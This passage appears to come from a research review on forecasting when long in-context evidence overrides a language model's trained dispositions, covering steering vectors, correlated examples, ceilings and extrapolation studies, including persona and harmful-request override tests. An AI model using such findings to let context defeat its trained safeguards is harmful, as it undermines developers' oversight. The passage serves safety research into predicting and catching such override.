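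The correct answer was 64 in both cases, but the models' answers ranged from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the summary. The largest models, with up to 397 billion parameters, were no closer than the smallest. In five of the six models tested most closely, when a record and a summary had produced nearly the same estimate, the two estimates then moved by amounts that differed by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. When three models wrote out the counts before answering, the old evidence was worth 58 to 67 tosses, whether it was given as a record or a summary.

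A forecast therefore needs measurements at several context lengths, in the same format and with the same question as the contexts it covers. The result also limits forecasts that include steering. When Li and colleagues added a steering vector only at the end of the record, sixteen new tosses largely undid its effect in both 8-billion-parameter models. A vector added throughout the record acts as the constant shift that the belief dynamics model assumes.

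### Similar and badly placed examples

Every growth law above treats $N$ as the amount of evidence. But shots that resemble each other carry less information than independent ones. If $r$ is the correlation between any two shots, a standard statistical formula gives the equivalent number of independent shots:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0.1$, 8 shots provide as much evidence as 4.7 independent ones, 16 provide as much as 6.4, and no number of shots provides more than 10 independent ones would. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ as the diminishing returns from correlated observations. If that is right, $\alpha$ depends on the set of shots as well as on the model, and a crossover point forecast from varied shots would be too early for repetitive ones.

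The effect of an example also depends on where it appears in the context. In Liu's experiments with identical labels, one correct example in a set of eight raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, but made no difference when it came first. Li and colleagues found that sixteen further tosses changed Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss when they were on a new line, but had no measurable effect when they were on the same line as the original 64.

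### Ceilings and unusable context

A curve may level off before it reaches the crossover point, and measurements at short contexts may not show that it will. In the example with $b = -4$, the probability of the new response is 0.09 at 8 shots and 0.20 at 16. A curve with a ceiling of 0.45 can pass through the same points and never cross over. At 32 shots, the probability would be 0.37 with the ceiling and 0.50 without it, so one more measurement would distinguish the two curves. With $b = -8$, the probability is below 0.02 even at 32 shots, and a ceiling of 0.45 would be almost undetectable.

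The chance-level results in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* are ambiguous for this reason, since they could be the middle of a rising curve or the level where it stops rising.

More text also doesn't help if the model can't use it. Arora and colleagues left out the last 10% of each context window because many models performed worse there. Llama-3.1-8B may reach a limit much sooner. When predicting the next toss, it gave a record of 64 tosses the weight of only 17, hardly more than it gave a record of 32. If the same limit applied to shots, a trained disposition with the weight of 20 examples in Heit's pooling formula would always outweigh the context. This is only an illustration, because the coin tosses did not conflict with any trained disposition.

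### Forecasts tested on new data

Two studies outside the research on override show that extrapolation can work over longer ranges. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted curves to results from prompts of at most 10,000 tokens, then predicted performance on longer ones. The errors were 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common-sense reasoning and 0.006 for translation. *EdgeBench* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the first 6.5 hours of AI agents' work on 134 tasks and predicted the average score through hour 12 within one point out of 100.

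The studies of override tested something else:

| Study | Data left out of the fit | Tested at greater lengths? | Override of training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues, personas and rotated labels | Some steering strengths | No | Yes |
| Kowalyshyn and colleagues, word graphs | Other sequences | No | No |
| Arora and colleagues, artificial data | The last 50 to 95% of each curve | Yes | No |
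| Arora and colleagues, language models | None | No | In the persona and harmful-request tests |
| *Context-aware Scaling Laws* | Prompts over 10,000 tokens | Yes | No |
| *EdgeBench* | Hours 6.5 to 12 | Yes, in working time | No |

None of these studies predicted a trained disposition's crossover point from measurements in short contexts and then tested the prediction in longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery made such a prediction for their fine-tuned model, but testing it would require a context about four times longer than the model accepts.

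The success of *EdgeBench* may also not carry over to a single prompt. Its curves were precise only for averages across many tasks, but a developer who wants to stop an agent before it crosses over needs a forecast for that agent's own context.
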